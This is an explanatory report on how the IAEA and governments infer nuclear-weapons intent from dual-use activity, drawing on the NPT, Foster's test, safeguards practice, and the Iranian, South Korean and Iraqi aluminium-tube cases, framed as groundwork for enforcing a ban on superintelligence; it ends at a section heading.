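# Inferring weapons intent from dual-use nuclear activity, and what carries over to a ban on superintelligence

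## What the treaty forbids and how inspectors look for purpose

Dual-use nuclear technology has both a permitted use and a use in making nuclear weapons. Most of what a weapons programme needs is dual-use. Uranium enrichment plants also make fuel for power stations, and much of the equipment, explosives and computing that a bomb designer needs also serves ordinary industry or conventional armed forces. Outsiders can therefore seldom tell from any one machine whether a country is seeking a bomb. Governments and inspectors infer the purpose from indirect signs: who runs the work, what they buy, study and conceal, and what their papers contain.

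The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, or the Agency), which verifies that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use, has the most practice at inferring weapons intent. Its best-known inquiry began in 2002, when it started looking into undeclared activities in Iran. By 2008 its director general was referring to "possible military dimensions" of the programme, meaning signs of work relevant to a weapon. The Agency's governing board closed that inquiry in 2015, but in June 2025 it found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement over a newer set of questions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), inspectors have done almost no work in the country since the United States and Israel launched attacks on 28 February 2026.

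Anyone enforcing a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that would greatly outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, would face a similar problem. The chips, data centres and training methods used to build it are also used for AI products that nobody proposes to ban. How much of the nuclear experience carries over depends on how the nuclear rules work, starting with the treaty behind them.

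### Articles II, III and IV

The United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and more than 50 other countries signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) on 1 July 1968 (National Security Archive, *The Impulse towards a Safer World*, 2008). The treaty defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which are the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. All other members are non-nuclear-weapon states.

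Under Article II, in the text that the International Peace Institute (2010) reprints, each non-nuclear-weapon state promises "not to manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". It also promises not to seek or receive help in manufacturing them. Article III obliges the same states to accept safeguards, the inspections, measurements and reports by which the Agency verifies that they keep the promise. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, without discrimination and in conformity with Articles I and II. (Article I is the matching promise of the nuclear-weapon states not to hand over weapons or help others to make them.)

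The NPT defines "nuclear-weapon state" but not "nuclear weapon" or "manufacture". It also doesn't define "peaceful purpose", as the law article *What's Intent Got to Do With It* points out. Diplomats of the time could have written such definitions. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, defines a nuclear weapon and specifies that a missile is not part of the weapon if the two are separable. Among the NPT's undefined terms, "manufacture" causes the most trouble because making a bomb takes years and many steps. It is unclear whether manufacture begins with the ore, with the first centrifuge, with a computer model of an explosion, or only when someone puts the parts together.

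A non-nuclear-weapon state may not have a nuclear explosive for any purpose, though purpose matters for everything that comes before the explosive. In the 1960s many engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions for peaceful jobs such as digging canals. Brazil tried twice during the treaty negotiations to amend Article IV so that every party could develop explosive devices for civil use, but it failed (Shaker 2016).

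Shaker finds that the negotiators agreed unanimously that the treaty should not hamper access to peaceful nuclear technology. Willy Brandt, then West Germany's foreign minister, told his parliament in April 1967 that Germany would accept nothing that hindered peaceful use. How far the words "in conformity with Articles I and II" restrict Article IV's right to peaceful use is disputed. Shaker takes them to mean little more than respect for the limits on transferring and acquiring explosive devices. The New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV* reads the article more strictly and makes any right to receive benefits under it depend on whether a state fulfils its non-proliferation obligations.

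### Foster's test

In July 1968 the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee held hearings on whether to ratify the treaty. William Foster, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave a written answer to the question of which nuclear activities Article II prohibited. An earlier edition of the congressional briefing, the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2023), reprints his answer in full. Most of it repeats what American diplomats had already told other governments that asked what "manufacture" meant.

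Foster declined to define the word because, he wrote, a general definition could not deal with every situation one could imagine. Instead, he proposed that facts indicating that the purpose of an activity was to acquire a nuclear explosive device "would tend to show non-compliance". His examples were building an experimental or prototype device and producing components that "could only have relevance" to such a device. Putting an activity under safeguards would help to allay suspicion, but would not by itself settle whether the activity complied.

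He also listed activities that the United States would not consider violations in themselves. These included enriching uranium and stockpiling fissionable material in connection with a peaceful programme, so long as both were under safeguards. The list also included plutonium-fuelled power reactors, fast breeder reactors and research on plutonium metal.

Foster's examples are the easy cases. If a component has no use except in a nuclear explosive, its purpose is clear from the object itself. Dual-use work is harder because the same object is consistent with both an innocent purpose and a guilty one. For that work, he referred only to facts that indicate purpose, without saying which facts or how many.

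The US State Department filled some of this in when it accused Iran of violating Article II in 2005. Its report held that a judgement of compliance must rest on "the totality of the facts", including a judgement of the state's purpose, and it named the kinds of fact that it had in mind:

- undeclared nuclear facilities;
- purchasing patterns that do not fit a civilian programme, such as front companies and false statements about the end user;
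- security beyond what a peaceful installation needs;
- safeguards violations that look wilful;
- a programme that makes little sense for peaceful purposes and a great deal of sense for weapons.

The Congressional Research Service notes that not all experts accept this reading. The argument for it is that if only a finished device counted, a state could lawfully complete every step but the last and then finish the weapon before anyone could react. But purpose is a matter of judgement, and the judge is usually a government with interests of its own. Other delegations in 1968 put the burden of proof on those who suspected a weapons purpose. In a statement quoted in Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of teaching slides, the Dutch delegate Henri Eschauzier held that suppliers could not refuse nuclear assistance to a state until it was "clearly established" that the assistance would go into weapons,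 and that peaceful use should be presumed until then. This presumption is compatible with Foster's test, because it only assigns the burden of proving what the test requires, but together they make an accusation quite hard to sustain.

### One technology, two uses

Uranium enrichment can serve either power generation or weapons. Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and gas centrifuges raise that share by spinning a uranium gas at high speed. Power reactors mostly run on uranium enriched to a few per cent, while weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%. The same kind of centrifuge can produce both. Even highly enriched uranium does not prove weapons intent, because certain reactors use it as fuel. Iran's 2015 agreement with six powers capped its enrichment at 3.67%, but by 2023 Iran was producing material enriched to up to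 60%, according to the Congressional Research Service. That is far above what power stations need but below the usual weapons level.

Plutonium, the other main bomb material, raises the same question. Iran said the heavy-water reactor it was building at Arak would produce medical isotopes. The reactor's spent fuel would also have contained plutonium well suited to weapons. But Iran would have needed a separate plant to extract it, and the Congressional Research Service knows of no evidence that Iran had one.

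A bomb needs more than fissile material. In an implosion device, conventional explosives surround a core of fissile material and drive it inwards from all sides at once, so that the squeezed core sustains a chain reaction. If the explosives do not go off together, the device fails or gives a poor yield. Inspectors therefore ask about work on precisely timed explosions, among other things, but makers of conventional munitions do this work too.

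Capability, activity, purpose and decision are easy to confuse. Capability is what a state could do with its plants, material and people, and activity is what it is actually doing. Purpose is what the people who direct an activity want it for. A decision, here, is a government's choice to build a weapon. A state can have any of these without some of the others. Past US intelligence assessments, as summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), held without contradiction that Iran at some point had the capacity to produce nuclear weapons, that it had halted its weapons programme, and that it had not mastered all the technologies it would need.

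Article II does not forbid the ability to make nuclear weapons, but under Foster's test a state breaks the treaty if its laboratory builds a component that has no other use, even if the government has never decided whether to have a bomb. Hedging, which means building the ability to make a weapon without deciding to make one, is harder to judge. A hedging state with a plausible story about reactor fuel can stay within Foster's list of permitted activities for years. Neither Foster's answer nor the treaty text resolves whether enriching uranium to keep the option of a bomb counts as a "peaceful purpose".

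### Correct and complete

Non-nuclear-weapon states conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the Agency, based on a model text called INFCIRC/153. The state declares its entire inventory of certain nuclear materials and the facilities connected with them. Inspectors then check that the declaration is correct, meaning the material and facilities are as the state describes them, and complete, meaning nothing is missing from it.

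For two decades the Agency in practice mainly checked that states' declarations were correct. Iraq showed what this could miss. It was a party to the NPT with a comprehensive agreement. Inspectors regularly visited its declared material at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre, near Baghdad, and found it in order. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to open its weapons programmes to inspection. Agency teams then discovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium by several methods and to design a bomb. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha itself, near the buildings that inspectors used to visit. Iraq's declaration had been correct as far as anyone could tell, but it was badly incomplete.

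The Agency first turned to a power it already had on paper, the special inspection, which can reach places that a state has not declared. Two of its documents from 1991 set out when it may demand one. According to the Congressional Research Service, it may do so when it has plausible information about undeclared material or an undeclared plant and the state does not adequately explain that information. A request starts with consultations with the state and can end in a dispute before the Agency's board, so it is a drastic step to take on suspicion alone.

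The larger reform was the Additional Protocol, whose model text the Agency's board approved in 1997. A state may sign it in addition to its basic agreement, and it widens both the information the state must give and the places inspectors may enter. *The potential of open source information in supporting Acquisition Pathway Analysis*, by Renda, Kim and colleagues, shows the difference for analysts at headquarters. Without the protocol, the Agency relies mainly on public sources, such as trade data and scientific papers, for information on a state's fuel-cycle research, uranium mines and trade in equipment. Once the protocol is in force, the state declares these things itself, and analysts use public sources to corroborate what it declares.

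Renda and colleagues also list the three objectives of present-day safeguards: detecting undeclared material and activities, misuse of declared facilities, and diversion of declared material. Ordinary inspections usually cover misuse and diversion. Undeclared activity is much harder to detect, and the Agency believes it cannot properly address the problem without an Additional Protocol. Even with a protocol, a small enrichment plant may be very difficult to spot, particularly before it starts running. The protocol is also voluntary. Iran signed one in December 2003, never ratified it, dropped it in 2006, applied it again from 2016 and stopped in February 2021. Member states disagree about how far the Agency may pursue weapons work that involves no nuclear material.

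### Who assesses, who finds and who acts

The Agency's Secretariat, made up of the director general and the staff, including the inspectors, collects and assesses the evidence. Under the Agency's statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who reports it to the Board of Governors, a body of member states. The Board can find a state in non-compliance, call on it to put matters right, and report it to the UN Security Council. Only the Council can impose binding demands and sanctions on UN members. In Iran's case, the Board found non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Council in February 2006, and the Council then adopted six resolutions by 2010.

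In 2005 the Board found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement, mainly by failing to report material and facilities, but did not find that Iran was making a weapon. The resolution addressed purpose indirectly, citing a history of concealment and a resulting "absence of confidence" that the programme was exclusively peaceful, which the Board treated as a question for the Security Council. The June 2025 resolution took a similar approach. The Board found that Iran had failed to cooperate fully with the Agency's investigation, and that the director general's inability to give an assurance that the programme was exclusively peaceful raised questions within the Security Council's competence. The resolution set no date for a report to the Council, and in June 2026 the Board was still leaving the report's timing and content open. Eschauzier wanted suppliers to assume peaceful use until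 someone clearly established the contrary, whereas the Board regarded missing assurance as enough to bring the matter within the Council's competence.

No international body is responsible for applying Foster's test. The treaty has no procedure for deciding that a party has broken Article II, and according to the Congressional Research Service, the Security Council has never declared Iran in violation of the NPT. Individual governments judge for themselves, as the State Department did in 2005. This has mattered less than one might expect, because the Council acted on Iran's safeguards breach anyway. Still, most formal findings in this field concern reporting and cooperation, which are much easier to establish than purpose.

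### The Physical Model and the strength of a sign

Agency analysts use the Physical Model to help recognise undeclared nuclear work. It is a set of volumes that describe each step of the nuclear fuel cycle and every known process for carrying it out. For each process, the volumes list the equipment, materials and techniques that go with it, called indicators, and rate each one as strong, medium or weak. Agency staff and consultants from member states first drafted the model in the late 1990s, during the reforms that followed the discovery of Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme. *Reorganizing the Physical Model to Enhance Its Value to the IAEA* (Reed and Feldman, 2021) describes how analysts use it, for example to check whether the equipment a state reports fits the activity it declares, or to recognise that a purchase of dual-use goods may be for nuclear work.

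Renda and colleagues define these ratings by whether an indicator is necessary or sufficient for a given activity. A strong indicator is both, a medium one is necessary but not sufficient, and a weak one is neither. Reed and Feldman instead define them by how specific the indicator is to one step of the fuel cycle. Their definition seems more workable, because the other gives no rating to an item that proves a process but that some builders manage without. Few items are strictly necessary. A centrifuge rotor, for example, can be made of a special steel or carbon fibre, so neither material is essential.

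Reed and Feldman would add further scales to the rating, including one for how necessary an indicator is and another for how much it matters to safeguards, whatever step it belongs to. Their example for the second is uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin. It occurs in several processes, so its presence doesn't identify any one of them, but any inspector who found it unexpectedly would want an explanation.

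A strong indicator in this sense points to an activity, such as uranium enrichment, but may not reveal its purpose. Specificity also applies to purpose, and a likelihood ratio can measure it. The ratio is the share of weapons programmes that show a sign divided by the share of civilian programmes that show it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a certain purchase turns up in 20% of weapons programmes and 0.5% of civilian ones. The ratio is 20 divided by 0.5, or 40. Multiplying the earlier odds of a weapons programme by this ratio gives the updated odds. An analyst who starts with a probability of 10% has odds of 1 to 9. Once the analyst sees the purchase, the odds become 40 to 9, a probability of about 82%.

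Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 2,000 imaginary programmes, 200 are for weapons. If 40 of the weapons programmes and 9 of the 1,800 civilian ones make the purchase, then 40 of the 49 programmes that make it are for weapons.

The starting suspicion matters a good deal. With 1% in place of 10%, the same purchase leads only to about 29%. The share among innocent programmes matters just as much, as these invented cases show:

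| Seen in weapons programmes | Seen in innocent programmes | Likelihood ratio | A 10% suspicion becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5% | 40 | about 82% |
| 20% | 2% | 10 | about 53% |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | about 14% |

The sign in the bottom row occurs in nearly every weapons programme, but it is almost worthless as evidence because most innocent programmes show it too. Practically no innocent programme has the components Foster described as relevant only to a bomb, so a single confirmed find is close to proof.

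Not finding a sign is also evidence, though often weak evidence. If the purchase in the first row is absent, the 10% suspicion falls only to about 8%, because four out of five weapons programmes would not have shown it anyway. An analyst learns much more from the absence of something that every weapons programme needs, which is a good reason to record how necessary an indicator is as well as how specific. Concealment weakens the inference further, because a state that hides its programme well will show fewer signs of it. Renda and colleagues list the usual methods, including buying through several intermediaries and mixing suspicious orders with legitimate ones.

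Nobody has measured frequencies to put into the table. There have been few weapons programmes, and the Physical Model's grades come from the judgement of staff and consultants. The share among innocent programmes is easier to get wrong than the share among weapons programmes, because it depends on which innocent explanations the analyst thinks of. A high-speed detonator may be very rare in civilian nuclear laboratories but quite common among firms that make conventional munitions. An analyst who compares a suspect country only with peaceful nuclear programmes will get a ratio that is far too high if the country also has an ordinary arms industry.

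## Who did the work and what they bought

A munitions factory and a reactor laboratory can both order a high-speed camera for ordinary reasons, so an analyst learns little from the order without knowing the buyer. The Agency therefore asked, in its inquiry into Iran, who had run the suspect activities and what those people had tried to buy.

### Iran's projects and the people who ran them

The IAEA's fullest account of the organisation is in an annex to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2011). Member states supplied much of the information, and the IAEA added what Iran had told it and what its own staff had found. The IAEA judged the information credible overall, but Iran dismissed the central documents as forgeries.

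According to the annex, Iran set up the Physics Research Centre in 1989 at Lavisan-Shian, a site in Tehran. Member states told the Agency that the centre managed an undeclared nuclear programme, under a scientific committee of an institute that coordinated research for the Ministry of Defence. Iran confirmed the date and place but said the centre had prepared the country to limit casualties from nuclear attacks and accidents and had advised the ministry on science. It said this work stopped in 1998.

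According to the member states' information, Iran had brought the centre's work together by the late 1990s or early 2000s in the AMAD Plan, an organised programme with Mohsen Fakhrizadeh as its executive officer. Its administration became known as the Orchid Office. Most of the plan's activity seems to have taken place in 2002 and 2003. Senior officials ordered a halt in late 2003, apparently because they were worried about security in Iraq and neighbouring countries. Staff stayed on to record what each project had achieved, then cleaned or disposed of equipment and workplaces to leave little evidence of the work. Iran also cleared the whole Lavisan-Shian site at about this time and said it did so to return the land to the city.

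The write-ups are hard to interpret. A government that wanted to keep the option of building a bomb would want a good record of its engineers' progress, but so would the managers of almost any cancelled engineering project.

Fakhrizadeh kept the leading role in the later work. A new body called SADAT, which also reported to the Ministry of Defence, took over some of the earlier activities. Its centres, of which there were at least seven, worked openly on subjects with conventional military uses, and some of these subjects were also relevant to nuclear weapons. University laboratories and students did part of the research. In 2008 Fakhrizadeh became head of Malek Ashtar University of Technology in Tehran. A member state told the Agency that in February 2011 he moved to a neighbouring site to lead the Organisation of Defensive Innovation and Research, known by its Farsi initials as SPND.

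Who managed the work matters because most of its parts have other uses. If separate users had wanted them for separate reasons, we would expect to find the uranium chemistry at the civilian Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, the detonators in the munitions industry and the warhead studies among the missile builders. A single management makes a shared purpose more likely, but this is fairly weak evidence because any defence ministry runs dozens of unrelated projects. Shared management is much stronger evidence if one project exists to supply another.

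The Agency eventually found such a connection between two of the AMAD projects. Project 5 was to provide uranium for an enrichment programme that Iran had not disclosed. It included the "green salt" project, numbered 5.13. Green salt is uranium tetrafluoride, which chemists can turn into either the gas used in centrifuges or uranium metal. Project 111 was a set of engineering studies on fitting a new payload into the nose of the Shahab 3 missile. As late as May 2008 the Agency could not demonstrate to Iran that the two projects were connected. Later it saw documents which, by its account, showed that Iran would have enriched the uranium from Project 5, converted it to metal and put the metal into the warhead studied in Project 111.

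Each project, taken alone, could be explained without a nuclear weapons program. Project 5 might have been a secret effort to make reactor fuel, which would have breached Iran's reporting duties but not shown that it was working on a weapon. Project 111 might have been for a conventional warhead, and the Agency acknowledged that its activities "may be relevant to the development of a non-nuclear payload". The connection between the projects rules out both explanations, because reactor fuel doesn't go into a missile and a conventional warhead doesn't need enriched uranium.

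Invented figures show how much evidence linking two projects can matter. Suppose that a secret uranium project doubles the odds of a weapons programme and that a study of a new missile payload triples them. An analyst who starts at 10% reaches 40% after learning of both. If a paper showing that one project feeds the other is 20 times as likely to exist in a weapons programme as outside one, the estimate rises to about 93%, provided the paper is genuine. Doubt about the paper would also weaken the evidence for the two projects, because most of what the Agency knew of the AMAD Plan came from one collection of documents.

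By 2015 the Agency had concluded that the green salt process was technically flawed and of low quality compared with what Iran already had in its declared fuel cycle. It is odd for a state to secretly design a worse process than the one it has declared. Secrecy may explain this, if the designers had no access to the civilian organisation's engineers, but the poor design is also a reason for some caution about how serious Project 5 was.

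### "Suitable for the coordination"

In July 2015 Iran and the IAEA agreed on a road-map for settling all the open questions by the end of the year. According to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015), Iran denied that it had ever had a coordinated programme to develop a nuclear explosive device, and specifically denied that the AMAD Plan and the Orchid Office had existed as elements of such a programme. This did not rule out that both had existed in some other form. In the same talks, Iran confirmed "a significant proportion" of the IAEA's information about the organisational structures. The IAEA did not publish a list of what Iran had confirmed, but some of it would have been familiar, since Iran had acknowledged years before that bodies linked to the Ministry of Defence took part in some of its undeclared nuclear activities.

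The Agency concluded that before the end of 2003 Iran had an organisational structure "suitable for the coordination" of a range of activities relevant to developing a nuclear explosive device. This is a statement about capability, since a structure can be suitable for coordinating work that nobody coordinates. In its overall assessment the Agency went further, stating that a range of such activities had taken place before the end of 2003 "as a coordinated effort", which is a statement about activity.

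Neither sentence gives the purpose of the effort. The word "relevant" doesn't establish one, since an oil company's detonator can be relevant to a bomb if it fires precisely enough. The Agency's conclusion on the structure also gives no names. It leaves out the AMAD Plan and Fakhrizadeh, although the Agency summarised its earlier information about both a few paragraphs above, and it doesn't identify who in the Iranian government gave the orders.

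Chin and Lincy (2015), in *Questions Remain in “Final” Report on Iran’s Alleged Weapons Work*, summarise the Agency as finding that Iran had a "coordinated" programme to develop a nuclear weapon through the end of 2003. The Agency did not state that purpose; Chin and Lincy added it. Many readers would infer the same from the tie between Project 5 and Project 111, and they may well be right. The Agency probably did not go that far because, although Iran had confirmed some facts about the organisations involved and their functions, the evidence of what the organisations were for still came mainly from documents that Iran rejected.

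The Agency's position on the years after 2003 softened. In 2011 it stressed that Fakhrizadeh had kept his role and that some of the later work would be highly relevant to a weapons programme. In 2015 it concluded that some activities took place after 2003 but were not part of a coordinated effort. So having the same man in charge under the same ministry was not enough to show that a programme had survived.

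### South Korea's undeclared experiments

Iran's was not the only undeclared nuclear work to reach the Board in these years. On 23 August 2004 South Korea told the Agency that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI), in Daejeon, had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000 and had not reported it. The disclosure came with South Korea's first declaration under its Additional Protocol, which had entered into force that February. Inspectors were in the country within a week, and over the next three months more came out. The quantities are those in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004):

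| When | Work | Quantities |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–81 | Chemical enrichment | 700 g of natural uranium oxide used; a very small amount enriched to 0.72% |
| 1981–82 | Plutonium separation | 2.5 kg of depleted uranium irradiated, forming about 0.7 g of plutonium; under 40 mg expected in the resulting solution |
| 1980s | Conversion to metal | About 154 kg of natural uranium metal |
| 2000 | Laser enrichment | 3.5 kg of natural uranium metal used; 200 mg enriched to 10.2% on average and to 77% at most |

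A bomb takes kilograms of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so these amounts were of no direct military use.

The laser work grew out of a legitimate KAERI project that used lasers to separate the isotopes of non-nuclear metals such as gadolinium and thallium. The Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* reports that the project originally aimed to obtain gadolinium-157, which absorbs neutrons. South Korea stated that about 14 scientists took part in the uranium experiments and that only KAERI's president had authorised them. Nautilus reports that KAERI told its own ministry nothing until late June 2004, apparently believing it could hide the experiments because the amount of uranium was so small. South Korea attributed the plutonium work to the scientific interest of the people involved.

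South Korea had not been open with inspectors before this. It refused Agency requests to visit the laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003. In March 2004 it let inspectors in but did not let them take environmental samples, and it still maintained that the laser research used no nuclear material. The Agency had also found two suspicious particles in samples from 1997 and raised them with South Korea in 1999, but South Korea admitted the plutonium experiment only in March 2004. In 1983 it had told the Agency that the irradiated fuel was a discarded assembly that had never been irradiated.

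The Agency nevertheless found nothing resembling the structure in Iran. Its report describes no military body in charge, no cover companies, no work on an explosive device and no equivalent of Project 111 to which the uranium could be connected. The small quantities do not settle the purpose on their own, because a state that wanted to keep open the option of building a weapon might begin with the same laboratory experiments in conversion, enrichment and plutonium separation. The government itself claimed that it hadn't known, and the Agency wrote that it would look further into who had authorised the laser work.

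The Board of Governors dealt with the case on 26 November 2004 without a resolution. The chair read out the Board's conclusion, which IAEA (2004) prints in full. The Board shared the director general's view that the failure to report was "of serious concern". It also noted that the quantities were not significant and that nothing indicated the experiments had continued, and it welcomed South Korea's corrective actions and active cooperation. It made no finding of non-compliance and did not refer the matter to the Security Council.

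Three days later the Board adopted its sixth resolution on Iran. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) calls the contrast unjust. It notes that the Agency reported on both countries in the same week of November 2004, and argues that South Korea had admitted every kind of safeguards violation that inspectors had found in Iran up to 2003. It adds that only South Korea had enriched uranium to a level useful only for weapons.

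The argument about enrichment is weak. The 77% was a peak in a sample of a fifth of a gram that averaged about 10%. Laser separation can enrich strongly in a single pass, so the figure reflects the method at least as much as anyone's aim. The comparison of violations is closer, since both countries had failed to report conversion, enrichment and plutonium separation. But the article leaves out that Iran had also secretly begun building a large underground enrichment plant at Natanz, obtained centrifuge technology through a clandestine supply network, and used organisations linked to its Ministry of Defence.

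Global Issues has a better case on procedure. The Board's stated reasons for leniency concerned quantity, whether the work had stopped, and cooperation, but not purpose. South Korea's cooperation had been poor until 2004. Iran too had announced a policy of full disclosure in October 2003 and was applying its Additional Protocol when the Board met. The Board could reasonably have treated the two differently because of the scale and organisation of the Iranian work, but it did not give that reason in its South Korean conclusion.

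### Iran's purchases and its cover companies

Knowing the people also allowed the Agency to interpret purchases. The annex of 2011 lists goods and services that individuals associated with the AMAD Plan bought or tried to buy, all of which have civilian uses as well:

- high-speed electronic switches and spark gaps, which can fire detonators;
- high-speed cameras, which can record explosive experiments;
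- neutron sources, which can calibrate instruments that measure neutrons;
- equipment for detecting and measuring radiation;
- training courses on topics such as neutron calculations and the behaviour of shock waves.

None of these is suspicious by itself. Machines that break up kidney stones use spark gaps, and oil companies lower neutron sources into wells. A munitions laboratory would have good reason to want the switches, the cameras and a course on shock waves, while a reactor institute would want the neutron sources and a course on neutron calculations. It is less common for the same people to want both. Designers of an implosion weapon want both because a burst of neutrons has to start the chain reaction in the compressed core.

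In 2005 a member state told the IAEA that Iranian representatives had met officials of an institute in a nuclear-weapon state in 1997 and asked for training in both neutron calculations and how shock waves act on metals. Iran replied in 2008 that nothing supported this claim. Iran said the Physics Research Centre's purpose was protection against nuclear attack. That would explain some of the radiation detectors and perhaps the neutron sources, but it explains fast switches less easily.

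Iran gave specific answers about only a few items. In September 2015 it confirmed that it had enquired about a particular high-speed camera, but said the camera was for a conventional purpose and that it had never bought it. It again denied that a company named by the IAEA had tried to acquire high-speed switches. The IAEA knew of no attempts to buy items of this kind after 2007 and had received no new information on the subject since 2011. Its overall assessment in 2015 includes conclusions about detonators, modelling and the organisation, but none about procurement.

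The Agency also reported in 2011 that ostensibly private companies had hidden the real purpose of purchases under Iran's AMAD Plan. According to several member states, one such company, Kimia Maadan, was a cover for chemical engineering work under the plan and also helped the civilian Atomic Energy Organization with procurement. When a front company serves both a military and a civilian programme, tracing an order to it doesn't show which programme the order was for.

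Iran replied that sanctions had made it hard for its Atomic Energy Organization to buy what it needed. In 2015 the Agency gave a similar account, saying that Iran had bought through companies not directly associated with that organisation or the Ministry of Defence, which disguised the final user, and mainly for its fuel cycle. The explanation is plausible for the later years but less complete for the earlier ones. Iran's covert procurement began in the late 1980s, and the Security Council did not impose sanctions until 2006, although the United States and some other governments had restricted sales to Iran long before.

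In 2005 the State Department included front companies in its list of signs of a weapons purpose. Using one shows that a buyer wants to hide something, but how strongly that suggests a bomb depends on what else the buyer has reason to hide. A country that cannot legally import ordinary goods will disguise its orders for those too, so a disguised order becomes weaker evidence of a weapons program, with a likelihood ratio that falls towards 1.

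### Iraq's aluminium tubes

Iraq's attempt to buy aluminium tubes is the best-documented case of analysts wrongly inferring a weapons purpose from a dual-use order. In 2000 Iraq's arms-procurement body, the Military Industrialization Commission, secretly asked a Baghdad trader for 60,000 tubes at about $15 each. David Albright, who runs a non-proliferation institute in Washington, traced the order in *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* (2003). He found that the trader had passed it to a company in Jordan, which located an Australian supplier, which used a Chinese manufacturer.

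The tubes were made of 7075-T6, a very strong aluminium alloy, and had an anodised coating. They were 81 millimetres across and 900 millimetres long, with walls 3.3 millimetres thick. The buyer had not specified the finish of the inner surface, so the first tubes came out rough inside. The Australian supplier said that the Jordanian firm had advertised the job on an aluminium industry website, and that he had dealt with it in the ordinary way by telephone, fax and e-mail.

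The Chinese factory had made only about 2,000 tubes when the United States objected. Albright reports that, as the supplier understood it, Washington told the Chinese government it was prepared to use military action to keep the shipment from arriving. The first container had already left Hong Kong in May 2001, and the Jordanian authorities later seized it with American officials present. When the supplier asked what the tubes were for, the Jordanian firm said that a Canadian company would machine them into flanges and pulleys for cars. A letter from the Canadian company supported this account, but when Albright telephoned the man who had signed it, he reached the owner of the Jordanian firm. According to a book that National Review quotes, the Iraqi agent instead said the tubes were for race-car parts in Lebanon.

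Iraq had to lie about the tubes whatever they were for, though its false stories looked incriminating. Security Council resolutions barred it from having aluminium tubing above a certain strength unless it imported the tubing through the UN, for permitted purposes, and let inspectors monitor it. The order met none of these conditions, so Iraq was breaching the resolutions even if it wanted the tubes for conventional rockets.

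#### Rotors or rockets

US intelligence agencies disagreed about the tubes almost from the start. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, by the panel that President George W. Bush asked to explain the intelligence failure over Iraq, sets out their positions. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) thought the tubes were most likely meant as the spinning rotors of gas centrifuges. It and the Defense Intelligence Agency argued that the alloy, dimensions, cost and tight tolerances far exceeded what any non-nuclear use required. Albright writes that the number of tubes suggested to the CIA a plant with tens of thousands of centrifuges. The US Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which the other agencies regarded as the national authority on conventional weapons, judged that the tubes were poor material for rocket bodies.

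The Department of Energy, which had the government's centrifuge experts, disagreed. It accepted that Iraq could make rotors from the tubes but thought the tubes were poorly suited to this and more likely meant for Iraq's 81-millimetre rockets. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, specialists from the Oak Ridge, Livermore and Los Alamos national laboratories reviewed the CIA's analysis and found that the tubes' dimensions were far from ideal for a centrifuge. They also found that the dimensions and alloy were identical to those of tubes Iraq had acquired for rockets in the 1980s. The State Department's intelligence bureau accepted the Energy Department's judgement.

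Rocket production would also explain the large number of tubes. According to a declassified document at the National Security Archive, the Iraqi rocket factory held more than 66,000 tubes of the same alloy and dimensions when the Agency inspected it in 1996. The Washington Post (2003) reported that the tubes Iraq tried to buy had an inscription that included the word "rocket".

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint judgement, on Iraq's weapons. Each of roughly ten agencies had one vote on the tubes, and the CIA's side won, with only the Energy and State Departments dissenting. The estimate called Iraq's pursuit of the tubes "compelling evidence" that it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. A month earlier Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, had told CNN that the tubes "really are only suited for nuclear weapons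 programs". She was claiming that they had no innocent use, but the agencies had been arguing only about which of two uses was more likely.

Agency inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and concluded, like the two dissenting departments, that the tubes were probably for the rockets. In March 2003 the director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no evidence that Iraq wanted them for anything else. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq the same month.

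The Iraq Survey Group, the team that searched the country for banned weapons, found that after 1991 Iraq had not tried to rebuild its ability to make nuclear weapons. It judged that the rocket programme was the best explanation for the tubes, and it found no evidence of an effort to design a centrifuge with an 81-millimetre aluminium rotor. Iraq's best centrifuges before 1991 had used imported carbon-fibre rotors. Ja'far Diya Ja'far, who had headed the old enrichment programme, told interviewers that making rotors from the tubes would have been possible but impractical. He also thought rockets would have made a poor cover story, because Iraq had trouble importing anything.

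The group also had an explanation for the tight tolerances, which had been the strongest argument for centrifuges. Iraq's rockets varied in range and accuracy, and engineers hoped more exact tubes would help. They had also gone back to the design of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. According to the survey group, some engineers tightened the specifications because the head of the Military Industrialization Commission demanded quick results and they feared being blamed for failures, or because they wanted to look effective. Corrosion in storage had caused misfires, which may be why the buyer wanted anodised tubes and careful packing.

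Some evidence did not fit the rocket explanation. Just before the war, Iraq was accepting lower-quality tubes it had made itself for the same rockets while still trying to buy the precise ones abroad, and it had used looser specifications in the past. The survey group attributed most of this to bureaucratic inefficiency and fear of senior officials. According to Arms Control Today's *Senate Panel Blasts Pre-War Intelligence*, the US Senate's intelligence committee went further in 2004, concluding that the information the agencies already had before the war pointed to rockets.

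#### Why experts read the tubes differently

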